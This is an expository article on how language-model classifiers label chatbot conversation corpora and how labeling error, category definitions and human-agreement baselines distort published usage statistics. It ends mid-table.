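# Measurement error when language models label real chatbot conversations

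## How chatbot conversations are turned into statistics

AI companies and academic researchers publish statistics on what people do with chatbots, such as the share of messages that concern work or ask for help with code. There are far too many conversations for people to read. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT handled 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. Users also share sensitive personal and business information with chatbots, so companies restrict which employees may open the logs. Researchers therefore draw a large sample (a conversation corpus), have a language model label each item in it, and count the labels. A language model that labels items according to a written instruction (a prompt) is called a classifier. Some of its labels are wrong, and the published statistics include those errors.

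### Who produces the statistics

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) presents the tool that Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, uses for this work. Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. Staff use it partly to find misuse. In one case, it grouped conversations from many accounts that all requested search-engine keywords on the same topic, and Anthropic removed the accounts. Anthropic also uses this kind of analysis to produce the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude across the economy. The index's purpose, according to the March edition (Anthropic, 2026), is to understand economic effects early enough for researchers and policymakers to prepare.

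OpenAI's counterpart is the study by Chatterji and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard. Its best-known result is that messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of consumer ChatGPT use in June 2024 to 73% a year later. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published studies of scientists. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) draws on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), published a day later, covers more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists who use ChatGPT.

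Outsiders rarely get access to company logs. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic let three research groups each investigate their own questions using about 250,000 Claude conversations, but they received only categories and percentages. Most academic work relies on public corpora instead. For the best known, *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to have their transcripts collected, and released a million conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M, of similar size, comes from a demonstration site for the Vicuna model and from Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) reports that that corpus covers 25 models and up to 210,000 internet addresses.

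Researchers usually filter such a corpus before labeling it. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) started from WildChat's 478,498 English transcripts, dropped immediate refusals and conversations tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, and randomly sampled 100,000 of the rest. A larger release, WildChat-4.8M, extends to July 2025, but its later months contain huge spikes in daily traffic. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used only the conversations from before September 2024, to avoid most of what it considered non-conversational activity.

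Users of a free research site are also an unusual group. Tamkin and colleagues found many requests in WildChat for Midjourney image-generator prompts, and many attempts in LMSYS-Chat-1M to test a model's limits. *WildVis* (2024), an interactive tool for browsing both corpora, also shows a distinct cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Because people may read the public corpora, they can check a label against the text. OpenAI tested its classifiers on WildChat for that reason.

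### Labeling messages with fixed categories

There are two main designs for turning a corpus of conversations into percentages. An invented conversation helps show how they differ. A user pastes in an email to a supplier about a late payment and asks for a politer version. In a second message, the user asks what an accrual is (an expense that a firm records before it pays the bill) and requests a practice question. The third and last message is just "another one, harder".

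In the ChatGPT study, the researchers wrote the categories in advance. They sampled about 1.1 million conversations and drew one message from each. They excluded deleted conversations, banned or deactivated accounts, and users who had opted out of model training, had given their age as under 18 or had not logged in. A more accurate classifier would not correct for these exclusions.

Suppose the draw picks the third message, which should count as tutoring, instead of the first, which would have counted as writing. Such chance differences even out over a million draws, but the effect of conversation length does not. Once the draw has selected a conversation, each message in a three-message exchange is ten times as likely to be picked as each message in a thirty-message exchange. The weights that Chatterji and colleagues describe match the sample to total message volume, which does not by itself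 correct this bias toward short conversations.

Next, Privacy Filter, an internal OpenAI language model, removes personal details. Here it should delete the supplier's name. If it deletes too much, it may also remove the clue that the email was business correspondence.

The classifier needs context, because a message like "another one, harder" is unclear on its own. Chatterji and colleagues supply the ten preceding messages and cut each message at 5,000 characters, which would remove the end of a long email thread that a user had pasted in.

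Five classifiers now label the message:

- One decides whether it seems likely to be part of someone's work.
- One sorts it into Asking (seeking information or advice), Doing (requesting a piece of output) or Expressing (neither).
- One picks among 24 topics.
- One picks among 332 work activities from O*NET, a catalogue of job characteristics that the US Department of Labor supports, or answers "ambiguous".
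- One looks in the user's next message for signs of satisfaction with the reply.

The prompt for labeling work use gives rewriting an HR complaint as an example of work and asking whether ice reduces pimples as an example of non-work. A practice question in accounting is harder to label because the user may be a bookkeeper at the office or a student at home, and the transcript may not show which. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that their categories often concern the user's intention, which they never observe directly.

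The classifier could also get the topic wrong. "Tutoring or Teaching" fits best, but it could plausibly choose "How-To Advice" or "Specific Info". For the headline figures, the researchers merge the 24 topics into seven groups. Confusing tutoring with how-to advice wouldn't affect those figures, because both belong to Practical Guidance. Choosing "Specific Info" would, because the message would be counted under Seeking Information instead.

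The last step is to multiply each category's estimated share by the total number of messages. OpenAI knows the total number of consumer messages exactly, about 2.6 billion a day in June 2025, and estimates only the shares. An error of one percentage point in the work share therefore makes the estimated number of work messages wrong by about 26 million a day.

### Summarizing and clustering conversations

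In Clio, a model summarizes each conversation, an algorithm groups similar summaries, and a model names the groups, so nobody writes the list of topics beforehand.

Tamkin and colleagues sometimes drew chatbot replies at random and kept the latest one from each conversation, which gives long conversations more weight. At other times they drew conversations directly, which weights them all equally. They used the first method to compare languages and the second to give an overview of common tasks, so percentages from the same paper can describe differently weighted populations.

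Claude then answers a question about each transcript, such as what the user's overall request was, in at most two sentences and without proper nouns. For the invented conversation, it might write that the user wanted a business email made more polite. This summary leaves out the accounting lesson, which took up two of the user's three messages. Tamkin and colleagues found that the summaries' main fault was omissions like this in long conversations that covered several topics. The later steps group the conversation by its summary alone, so they cannot recover what the summary left out.

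A second model converts each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The grouping algorithm, k-means, starts with a chosen number of centers, *k*. It assigns every summary to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its members, and repeats until little changes. Each summary ends up in exactly one cluster, even if it sits halfway between two. Tamkin and colleagues describe conversation types as a continuum without clean gaps, so some borders between clusters are arbitrary. The invented email might join a cluster on business correspondence under one value of *k* and a cluster on payment problems under another. Anthropic does not publish the values of *k* it uses, because people running coordinated abuse could use them to keep their activity too small to form a cluster.

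Claude receives 50 random summaries from each cluster and the 50 nearest summaries from outside it, then writes a short description of the cluster and a title of at most ten words. The title may fit most of the conversations in the cluster but misdescribe the rest. Claude then proposes broader headings and assigns each cluster to one of them, so a wrong assignment misplaces every conversation in the cluster.

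Tamkin and colleagues give examples from WildChat in which a conversation's meaning shifts as its cluster is grouped under broader headings. One user asked why a crew in the online game Roblox would want ranked matches while the top crews were online. The base cluster was about competitive gaming strategies, but the broader heading was "Analyze competitive gaming and sports business strategies". Another user's request to reduce the load on a graphics processor while training a language model ended up under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields", alongside a question in metaphysics. That heading is not false, but anyone counting conversations in the programming categories would miss this one.

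Finally, Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any whose description contains private information. Uncommon uses can therefore be missing from the published results. The whole procedure cost an estimated $48.81 for 100,000 conversations in 2024.

Recent studies combine the two designs. For the January edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) built its new measures by asking Claude the same questions about each transcript, such as whether the use was personal, educational or for work. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) added a classifier that sorts Claude's outputs into more than 30 fixed types. It also used clusters of requests to track narrower subjects by the hour. Recipe requests, for instance, were 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average.

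### Counting the errors

Under both designs, a conversation is either in a given category or outside it, so the same small table can describe the errors. As an example with invented numbers, suppose researchers test a classifier for tutoring requests on 1,000 messages. Each message also has a reference label, which the researchers treat as correct and which usually comes from human readers.

| | Reference: tutoring | Reference: not tutoring | Total |
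|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifier: tutoring | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Classifier: not tutoring | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true members that the classifier correctly includes, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-members that it correctly excludes, here 855 of 900, or 95%. The remaining 5% of non-members are wrongly included, and that share is the false positive rate.

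Precision is the share of messages labeled as tutoring that are actually tutoring requests. Here it is 80 of 125, or 64%. More than a third of the tutoring labels are wrong despite the high specificity, because other messages outnumber tutoring requests nine to one and even a low error rate among them produces many mistakes. If half of all messages were tutoring requests, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of 94%.

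Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right, here (80 + 855) / 1,000, or 93.5%. When a category is uncommon, accuracy can make a classifier look better than it is. A classifier that always answered "not tutoring" would be 90% accurate without finding a single tutoring request.

Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce. The reference labels mark 10% of messages as tutoring and the classifier marks 12.5%. If the two were unrelated, they would agree on "tutoring" for 0.10 × 0.125 = 1.25% of messages and on "not tutoring" for 0.90 × 0.875 = 78.75%, which makes 80% in all. Kappa is the observed agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

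κ = (0.935 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.675

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level. The classifier that always answers "not tutoring" scores 0. Published studies report different measures from this set, and the measures are not interchangeable. For example, Tamkin and colleagues report that Clio reached 94% accuracy across 20 topics on machine-written test conversations.

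### Labeling error and sampling error

In the table, tutoring makes up 10% of messages by the reference labels (the true prevalence) and 12.5% by the classifier's labels (the apparent prevalence). The classifier missed 20 tutoring requests and wrongly labeled 45 other messages as tutoring. Together, these labeling errors made the count 25 too high.

Sampling error comes from looking at only some of the conversations. For a simple random sample of *n* messages and an estimated share *p*, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If *p* is 12.5% and *n* is 500, the margin is 2.9 percentage points, and the interval from 9.6% to 15.4% still contains the true share of 10%. With 1.1 million messages, the margin falls to about 0.06 points, and the interval runs from 12.44% to 12.56%.

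The larger sample has made the estimate far more precise, but it is still 2.5 points too high. The classifier's error rates stay the same however many messages it labels, and a margin of error computed from the sample size doesn't account for those errors. Only a better classifier, or a correction based on its known error rates, would bring the estimate closer to 10%.

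## How the choice of categories shapes the counts

In the tutoring example, the count was too high because some labels were wrong. A published percentage can also mislead when every label is right, if the researchers defined the category differently from what a reader would expect. A better classifier would not fix this, because it would still use the same definition.

Studies of advice-seeking define it very differently. Chatterji and colleagues classed 49% of ChatGPT messages as Asking, which covers seeking information or advice. Baek, Lee and Shin (2026), in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, searched three public corpora for advice-seeking prompts and kept 16,447 of 1.77 million, or 0.93%. They cite the ChatGPT figure as a sign of how common advice-seeking is, but their own category is much narrower. OpenAI's classification prompt gives "Who was president after Lincoln?" as an example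 of Asking. Baek and colleagues counted only opening messages in which the user wants help with a decision about their own situation, and they excluded factual questions and healthcare. Of the prompts rejected in the first stage of their search, 0.4% to 1.6% did seek advice, but adding those back would raise the share to about 2% at most. The corpora have different users, but the definitions probably account for most of the remaining gap.

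### Messages, conversations or users

Suppose 10 of 100 conversations are about code and have 30 user messages each, while the other 90 have 5 each. Code accounts for 10% of the conversations but 40% of the messages (300 of 750). If one programmer held all 10 coding conversations and 90 other people held one each, code would account for about 1% of users.

Chatterji and colleagues drew one message from each conversation, which would give 10% in this example. Their results may therefore be closer to shares of conversations, although they report them as shares of messages.

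Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) counted whole conversations in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, the first paper of the Anthropic Economic Index. They worried that programmers who open many short conversations to fix bugs would inflate the figures for computing. When they counted accounts instead, the shares of the broad occupational categories barely changed. They did not make the same comparison for messages.

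### One label or several

Many conversations fit more than one category, so the labeling prompt needs a rule for choosing. With OpenAI's topic prompt, the model picks the one capability most relevant to the user's last message, while with Anthropic's occupational prompt, it picks the task most relevant to the whole conversation. Handa and colleagues also tried allowing up to three tasks per conversation and got similar results.

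The rule matters more when categories overlap heavily. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) describes the methods of a study of emotional conversations, drawn from a sample of 4.5 million. The researchers allowed several labels per conversation because human raters had trouble agreeing on one. For example, a user who describes trouble at work might want advice about a colleague, coaching on promotion and help with burnout in the same conversation. In every category except sexual roleplay, most conversations also received the label for interpersonal advice. A one-label rule that favored interpersonal advice could therefore have removed more than half of the conversations from companionship or counseling.

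When researchers allow several labels per conversation, the shares can add up to more than 100%, and minor features count as much as the conversation's purpose. Handa and colleagues had Claude list every occupational skill that its replies displayed. Active listening was the second most common, which they attribute to Claude's habit of rephrasing what users write and asking clarifying questions. These labels may well be correct, but they are poor evidence that users wanted Claude to listen to them.

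### Catch-all categories

A classifier also needs a way to handle conversations that fit no category. OpenAI's topic prompt lets it answer "other" or "unclear". The prompt for work use offers only yes or no, though Chatterji and colleagues report similar results when they added an "uncertain" option. Anthropic's occupational prompt has no such option, so once a conversation has passed an initial screening, Claude must choose one of the listed tasks, even if none fits well.

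Leaving the uncertain cases out of the total raises every other share. Suppose a classifier labels 30 of 100 conversations as automation, 40 as augmentation (working together with the user) and 30 as "none". Automation is 30% of all conversations but 43% of those not labeled "none". Handa and colleagues told Claude to answer "none" liberally when it sorted conversations this way, and the shares they published add up to 100% with "none" left out.

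Studies also differ in what they put in their catch-all category. Baek and colleagues put requests for summaries and arguments in "Other & General", whereas the ChatGPT study counts them as Writing. "Other & General" was also one of the hardest categories to label. Baek and colleagues measured their classifier's performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity and reaches 1 only when both are perfect. Measured against each of two human annotators, the classifier scored 0.41 and 0.35 on "Other & General", compared with 0.96 and 1.00 on relationships and emotions.

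### Testing a boundary with examples

Chatterji and colleagues distinguish two of their largest groups, Seeking Information and Practical Guidance, by whether the answer depends on the user. A request for the Boston Marathon's qualifying times is Seeking Information because the answer is the same for every user, while a request for a workout plan based on one runner's goals and fitness is Practical Guidance.

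The classifier does not apply that rule, because it chooses among the 24 narrower topics and not among the groups. The GitHub user cipherself (2025), in *openai-classifier-prompts*, reproduced the prompts from the study's appendix, including examples for each category. Some of them fall on an unexpected side of the boundary:

| Example in the prompt | Category | Published group |
|---|---|---|
| "How do black holes work?" | Tutoring or Teaching | Practical Guidance |
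| "What is regenerative agriculture?" | Specific Info | Seeking Information |
| "Recommend a good laptop under $1000." | Purchasable Products | Seeking Information |
| "Give me tips for reducing stress." | Health, Fitness, Beauty, or Self-Care | Practical Guidance |
| "I want you to be my AI girlfriend." | Games and Role Play | Self-Expression |

An explanation of black holes counts as Practical Guidance even though it needn't depend on who asks, while a laptop recommendation, which does depend on the buyer, counts as Seeking Information. Baek and colleagues would put the laptop request under "Personal Decisions & Recommendations". Each of these labels follows the instructions, so none is a classifier error.

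The division into Asking, Doing and Expressing has similar borderline cases. Chatterji and colleagues count a request for advice on recovering from a sports injury as Asking, but a request for a recovery plan that the user could print as Doing. The two replies might contain similar advice. Under OpenAI's prompt, the classifier must also choose Doing whenever any part of a message requests output that the model will mostly create, so a message that asks a question and then requests a table of the answers counts as Doing. This rule contributes to the 56% share of work-related messages labeled Doing, though the published figures don't show how much.

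### Occupational tasks and the people behind them

The O*NET database lists about 20,000 occupational tasks, too many to fit in one prompt. Handa and colleagues arranged them in a tree with 12 broad headings, 474 narrower ones and the individual tasks at the bottom. Claude chooses a heading at each level in turn, so a wrong choice at the top rules out the right task. If several occupations share a task, each conversation assigned to it is split equally among them, so four occupations would each receive a quarter of a conversation.

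The resulting label describes the work, whoever the user is. Someone planning their own meals can add to the count for dietitians, and someone planning a holiday can add to the count for travel agents. The share of sessions mapped to an occupation is therefore a poor guide to the share of users who work in it. In 2026 Anthropic surveyed Claude users and linked their answers to their usage. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but only 4% of sessions mapped to management occupations. Anthropic suggests that managers use Claude for tasks other than management.

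OpenAI also uses O*NET, but its prompt requires evidence that the user is personally trying to carry out the activity, while Anthropic's is for identifying the task the assistant performs. The two classifiers can therefore give the same conversation different labels and both be correct. If a student asks about the causes of the French Revolution, OpenAI's should record someone looking for information, while Anthropic's could reasonably record a teaching task.

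### Broad and narrow categories

Narrow categories are more informative but harder to assign. Handa and colleagues checked 150 conversations by hand and judged the chosen category acceptable in 95.3% of cases at the top level of the tree, 91.3% at the middle level, and 86% for individual tasks. Acceptability is a lenient standard because some O*NET tasks differ little from each other, so several may be acceptable for one conversation while only one is counted.

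Baek and colleagues tested two levels of detail in the categories. Two people and a language model each sorted the same 100 advice-seeking prompts into 7 broad groups and into 25 topics within those groups.

| Pair of labelers | Agreement, 7 groups | Kappa, 7 groups | Agreement, 25 topics | Kappa, 25 topics |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human and human | 76% | 0.72 | 73% | 0.70 |
| First human and model | 67% | 0.61 | 58% | 0.55 |
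| Second human and model | 67% | 0.61 | 60% | 0.57 |

The two annotators agreed almost as often on topics as on groups, and disagreed on about a quarter of the prompts either way. The model's agreement with them fell more from groups to topics. For seven to nine of the prompts, it chose the same group as a given annotator but a different topic within it.

Kappa can also understate the decline, because labelers agree by chance less often when they have more options. The figures for the two humans imply chance agreement of about 16% with 7 groups and 10% with 25 topics. In the figures from Baek and colleagues, the gap in kappa between the model and the humans grows from about 0.10 with the groups to 0.14 with the topics, though with only 100 prompts that increase could be due to chance. They treat the gap as about the same at both levels and conclude that the finer labels add no further systematic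 error.

Handa and colleagues had Clio group 2.8 million conversations by the user's request, then assigned each whole cluster to an O*NET task. They compared the resulting shares with those from labeling conversations one at a time. The correlation was at least 0.95 for broad occupational categories, 0.70 for occupations, and 0.47 for individual tasks. They attribute the lower correlations to near-duplicate tasks, such as one about diagnosing and fixing hardware or software problems and another about initial debugging. The clustered sample also covered different dates and included conversations with no link to an occupation, which may have lowered the correlations further. Even so, a ranking of individual tasks could be quite different if the researchers had clustered first.

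### Changing the ranking without changing a label

Researchers can change a headline result just by regrouping their categories. In mid-2025, Practical Guidance made up about 29% of ChatGPT messages, while Writing and Seeking Information made up about 24% each. Practical Guidance includes tutoring, which averaged about 10% of all messages over the study period. The table uses that average and keeps every message's original label.

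| Treatment of tutoring | Practical Guidance | Seeking Information | Writing | Tutoring |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Part of Practical Guidance, as published | 29% | 24% | 24% | – |
| A group of its own | 19% | 24% | 24% | 10% |
| Part of Seeking Information | 19% | 34% | 24% | – |

If tutoring is counted as a separate group, Practical Guidance falls from first place to behind both of the others. Moving tutoring into Seeking Information gives that group a clear lead. Either choice would be defensible, because the tutoring examples include questions about black holes and the French Revolution. Readers might conclude from the published grouping that people use ChatGPT mainly as an adviser, or from the last row that they use it mainly to look things up.

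Regrouping also changes which labeling errors matter. In the last row, mistaking a tutoring request for a factual question would make no difference.

### Programming: 4% or 37%

Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned computer programming. Handa and colleagues mapped 37.2% of Claude conversations to computer and mathematical occupations, nearly nine times as much. Part of the gap is due to definitions, because the occupational category also covers work such as network troubleshooting and data science. Adding mathematical calculation (3%) and data analysis (0.4%) to programming raises the ChatGPT share to 7.6%. Questions about connecting to wifi, which OpenAI counts as How-To Advice, might add a little more.

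The two studies also divide by different totals. Chatterji and colleagues included all sampled messages, while Handa and colleagues first removed conversations that did not "possibly involve an occupational task". To raise ChatGPT's 7.6% to Claude's 37.2%, such a filter would have to discard about 80% of ChatGPT messages while keeping every technical one. A separate classification found that 23% of the Claude conversations that passed the filter were not for work, although Chatterji and colleagues call these conversations work-related. Anthropic's cluster analysis, which used no such filter, produced similar relative shares for the broad occupational categories.

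The O*NET activity labels in the ChatGPT study provide the closest comparison. Chatterji and colleagues assigned 4.9% of all messages, and 10.8% of work-related ones, to "Working with Computers". Using the work-related figure narrows the gap with Claude from about nine to one to about three and a half to one. The match is still imperfect, because OpenAI's examples place a question about whether Python or JavaScript is better for a beginner under an activity about comparing technologies. Timing also complicates the comparison, since Technical Help fell from 12% of ChatGPT messages in July 2024 to about 5% a year later, while the Claude sample came from one week in December 2024.

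Differences between the companies' users probably explain much of the remaining gap. When Anthropic (2025) announced the index, it cautioned that coding might be overrepresented because it advertises Claude as a coding model. Its later survey supports this, since about 30% of respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which account for only 4% of US employment. But the survey took place in 2026 and left out infrequent users, so it can't show who was using Claude in December 2024. Separating the explanations would require running the same filter and classifier on both companies' conversations from the same period.

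### Companionship: 2% or first place

Chatterji and colleagues put 1.9% of ChatGPT messages under Relationships and Personal Reflection, and contrast this with Zao-Sanders's 2025 ranking of generative AI uses, where therapy and companionship came first. But the 1.9% figure doesn't measure companionship. One of the category's examples, "My wife is mad at me, and I don't know what to do", is a request for advice about another person. A request for an AI girlfriend belongs to Games and Role Play, which has 0.4% of messages, and a message asking how the chatbot's day was belongs to Greetings and Chitchat. A request for help with stress may fall under the health category.

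Anthropic defined companionship closer to its ordinary meaning. The user seeks friendship, social support, relief from loneliness or mutual emotional connection from the assistant or a character it plays. The marital problem would count as interpersonal advice, while the request for a girlfriend could count as companionship, romantic roleplay or both. Anthropic kept companionship separate from counseling but merged counseling with psychotherapy because their labels overlapped too much in pilot tests. It also left out content creation, such as writing advertisements for a coaching business. In a check on 116,015 conversations, its six categories covered 86% of those that Claude labeled emotionally significant. Many of the rest concerned medical information, dreams or poetry, which the researchers had deliberately excluded.

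Broadening the definition to include all games and role play raises the ChatGPT figure only to about 2.4%, far below tutoring at 10.2%. The conflict with Zao-Sanders comes more from what he counted. According to Chatterji and colleagues, he collected and labeled material from Reddit, Quora and online articles by hand. People may write publicly about a chatbot that helped them through a divorce and never mention the dozens of emails it corrected. He also treated therapy and companionship as one use, which can raise their rank just as regrouping tutoring does. First place also doesn't imply a large share, since the most common of a hundred narrow uses could account for only 2%.

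## What counts as the correct label when people disagree

Testing a classifier against reference labels is harder than the tutoring example suggests, because two careful people often label the same conversation differently. Whether either of them is right depends on the kind of question the classifier is used to answer.

### What a reference label can record

Some questions concern only what the text says. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat histories of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. One of its 28 categories ("codes") covers messages in which users explicitly say they feel alone or cut off from others. The evidence is in the message, so the reference label records what a careful reader finds there. Three annotators all agreed on 19 of 20 test messages.

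A user's intention, which Chatterji and colleagues never observe directly, is harder to label correctly because it is a fact about the user rather than the text. Annotators read the same kind of transcript as the classifier, so their reference labels for intention are also guesses. If a bookkeeper's practice question looks like homework, the annotators and the classifier may all give it the same wrong label. Only the user could say what they intended, for example by answering a question right after the conversation.

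Whether a task succeeded can also depend on events outside the transcript, such as whether the code ran or the landlord accepted the letter. In those cases, annotators can judge only whether the reply looks adequate. A user's thanks is some evidence of success, but people also thank a chatbot when they haven't yet noticed its mistakes.

When people disagree about which value a chatbot's reply expresses, there may be no fact that settles the question. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) define a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a chatbot's reply to a subjective question. In one of their examples, a user complains of a role mismatch at work. If the chatbot suggests reshaping the role, they would record "personal agency", but another reader could reasonably write "initiative". A reference label for a value therefore records one acceptable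 reading, and there may be several.

### The argument from human agreement

Researchers often judge a classifier by whether it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. No record of the right answers exists, so human judgment is the best available standard.
2. People agree with each other only to a limited degree.
3. A classifier cannot be expected to agree with people more than they agree among themselves.
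4. This classifier comes close to that level.
5. Its labels are therefore about as good as a person's, and so are the statistics computed from them.

Moore and colleagues reason this way. Their classifier, a Gemini model, reached a kappa of 0.566 against the majority label of three annotators on 560 messages. They call this comparable to the agreement among the annotators, which had a Fleiss' kappa (a version for more than two labelers) of 0.613. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) state the third step outright, describing human agreement as the practical ceiling for an automated scorer on subjective criteria.

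By this argument, the test becomes easier when people agree less, so a vague category can make a classifier look adequate.

### Comparing a classifier with a panel

The third step is also false when the reference label combines several people's labels. Averaging cancels out some of their individual quirks, so it is easier to agree with the average than with any one person.

Morabito and colleagues had three people and GPT-5 score 54 submissions on each of three tasks. The scores of any two people correlated at 0.298 on average, and GPT-5's scores correlated with the average of all three people at 0.301. That looks like a tie, but a fourth person would also have correlated better with the average than with a single person. If *k* people's scores correlate with each other at *ρ*, another person's scores should correlate with their average at about

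*ρ* / √((1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) / *k*)

The last column of the table applies this formula. It is approximate, because Morabito and colleagues used rank correlations.

| Task | Two people | GPT-5 and the average of three people | Expected for a fourth person |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recreating an image | 0.387 | 0.575 | 0.50 |
| Writing an outreach message | 0.280 | 0.171 | 0.39 |
| Inventing funny acronyms | 0.226 | 0.156 | 0.32 |
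| Average | 0.298 | 0.301 | 0.41 |

GPT-5 did better than a fourth person would be expected to do on images, where there was a target picture to compare against, and less than half as well on the other two tasks.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, measured this kind of baseline. They took three sets of human ratings of software work, left out one person at a time and compared that person with the median of the rest. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can account for how far apart two ratings are. When nine students rated the readability of code, a left-out student agreed with the median of the others at 0.40, while the best model from the original study agreed with the students' median at 0.28. The model therefore scored below a left-out student, even though its score was higher than the agreement among the students,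 which was 0.23. In all nine comparisons across the three sets, the original studies' best models scored below a left-out person, though some of the gaps could be due to chance. Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, did not consistently do better.

Moore and colleagues' comparison has the same mismatch, because they tested the classifier against the annotators' majority label and the annotators against each other. The classifier probably falls short of a person by more than the difference between 0.566 and 0.613.

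He and colleagues also explain why models can seem to outperform people on the most disputed items. On the code summaries that people disagreed about most, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median was 0.43 higher than a left-out person's. He and colleagues then put a person in the model's place and used the two remaining raters' disagreements to select the disputed summaries. That person's agreement was also higher, by 0.48 for one programming language and 0.39 for the other. Selecting items because certain people disagreed on them makes those people look unreliable, whether they are compared with a model or another person. A fair test needs one group of people to identify the disputed items and a different group to compare with the model.

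### Scattered errors and one-sided errors

The fifth step moves from individual labels to statistics, and equal agreement doesn't guarantee equally good statistics. Suppose 500 of 1,000 messages truly belong to a category. Two people, erring independently, each miss 50 of those messages and wrongly include 50 of the other 500. Each still counts 500 messages in the category, and they agree on 82% of all the messages, for a kappa of 0.64.

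Suppose a classifier finds all 500 members but wrongly includes 100 other messages. If its errors are unrelated to the people's errors, it also agrees with each person on 82% of the messages, with a kappa of 0.64. It makes as many errors as a person and does as well on the human-agreement test. But it counts 600 members instead of 500, because all of its errors are wrong inclusions.

In the chat-log study, Moore and colleagues chose half of their test messages because the classifier had flagged them, which makes false positives more common in that half. They chose the other 280 at random, ten for each code. In the random half, the majority of annotators applied the code being tested to 25 messages, while the classifier applied it to 49. The classifier's count was almost twice as high because it wrongly included 30 messages and missed only 6.

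Adding more models doesn't necessarily expose such a slant, because models can share it. In *How Do I ...?*, Neagu, Messer and colleagues (2026) had 11 language models classify students' questions to chatbots under four sets of categories from earlier education and language research. Three people labeled about 94 of the questions, a random tenth of those from an engineering course. On these questions, the models agreed with each other more (Fleiss' kappa 0.532) than the people did (0.472). Adding the people to the models lowered the kappa to 0.517.

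One set of categories included "interface", meant for questions about the learning software, such as whether students could change their answers later. In a second collection of questions, from a programming course, a student asked to see the backend API for a wrapper, which is a question about the code itself. All 11 models labeled it "interface". A study that used the models' consensus as the reference label would have counted all 11 wrong labels as correct.

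Morabito and colleagues used a second classifier that agreed with people clearly less than people agreed with each other. Their 162 participants each worked with a chatbot after reading a description that overstated, matched or understated its abilities. The classifier, Claude Haiku 4.5, labeled each message as collaborative or directive. For example, "Something funnier" is directive, while asking the chatbot to keep the animal theme but make it funnier is collaborative. Three people labeled 100 messages, and the kappa among them was 0.506. The classifier's kappa against their majority label was 0.269 overall, with 0.199 on the image task, 0.395 on outreach messages and 0.217 on acronyms.

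The main behavioral finding was that participants who had read the understated description wrote markedly more collaborative messages on the acronym task. Morabito and colleagues argue that the classifier's errors would only have obscured this difference, because the classifier had no information about which description a participant had read. That holds if the errors were equally common in every group. But participants who had read the overstated description also wrote shorter messages on this task. If the classifier tends to label short messages as directive, its errors could have exaggerated the difference.

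### Kappa and how common a category is

Kappa also changes with the share of messages that belong to the category, even if the classifier doesn't change. The table shows kappa for the tutoring classifier from earlier at different true prevalences, with sensitivity fixed at 80% and specificity at 95%.

| True prevalence | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 87.5% | 0.75 |
| 10% | 93.5% | 0.68 |
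| 1% | 94.9% | 0.22 |

As tutoring becomes rarer, chance agreement on "not tutoring" approaches 100% and leaves little room for agreement beyond chance, so each false positive lowers kappa more. Equally capable classifiers can therefore get a kappa of 0.22 on a rare category and 0.75 on a common one. For the same reason, kappa is usually higher on a sample enriched with likely members of the category than on ordinary conversations.

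Two codes from the chat-log study have very low kappas for different reasons. One covers messages in which the chatbot dismisses evidence against the user's beliefs. All three annotators rejected it for 16 of 20 messages, and a single annotator applied it to each of the other four. Kappa is −0.071, slightly worse than chance, because the annotators applied the code so rarely that chance alone would produce almost 88% agreement between any two of them. The other code covers messages in which the chatbot expresses a platonic bond with the user. The annotators disagreed about what this code meant. They were unanimous on only 10 of 20 messages, and their kappa was 0.111. The classifier's kappa against their majority was 0.028, and the majority applied the code to only one of the six messages the classifier flagged.

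For the first code, neither kappa nor the test accuracy shows how often the classifier's flags were right. None of the 20 test messages was labeled with the code, and the classifier flagged none of them, so its accuracy was 100%. In the full logs, it flagged 6,145 messages.

Some researchers also report Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement that is less distorted than kappa when some categories are much more common than others. Neagu and colleagues obtained an AC1 of 0.604 for the models and 0.560 for the people, so the models still agreed more, as they had with kappa. Uneven categories therefore don't explain the difference.

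### Two standards behind one label

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, had GPT-4o-mini judge whether users' tasks were completed by the end of each conversation. To check the labels, they drew 300 WildChat conversations, 100 from each of the model's three labels, and labeled them independently without seeing the model's answers. They skipped conversations in other languages. The table shows the 254 that both labeled.

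| | Second annotator: not completed | Second annotator: partly | Second annotator: completed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
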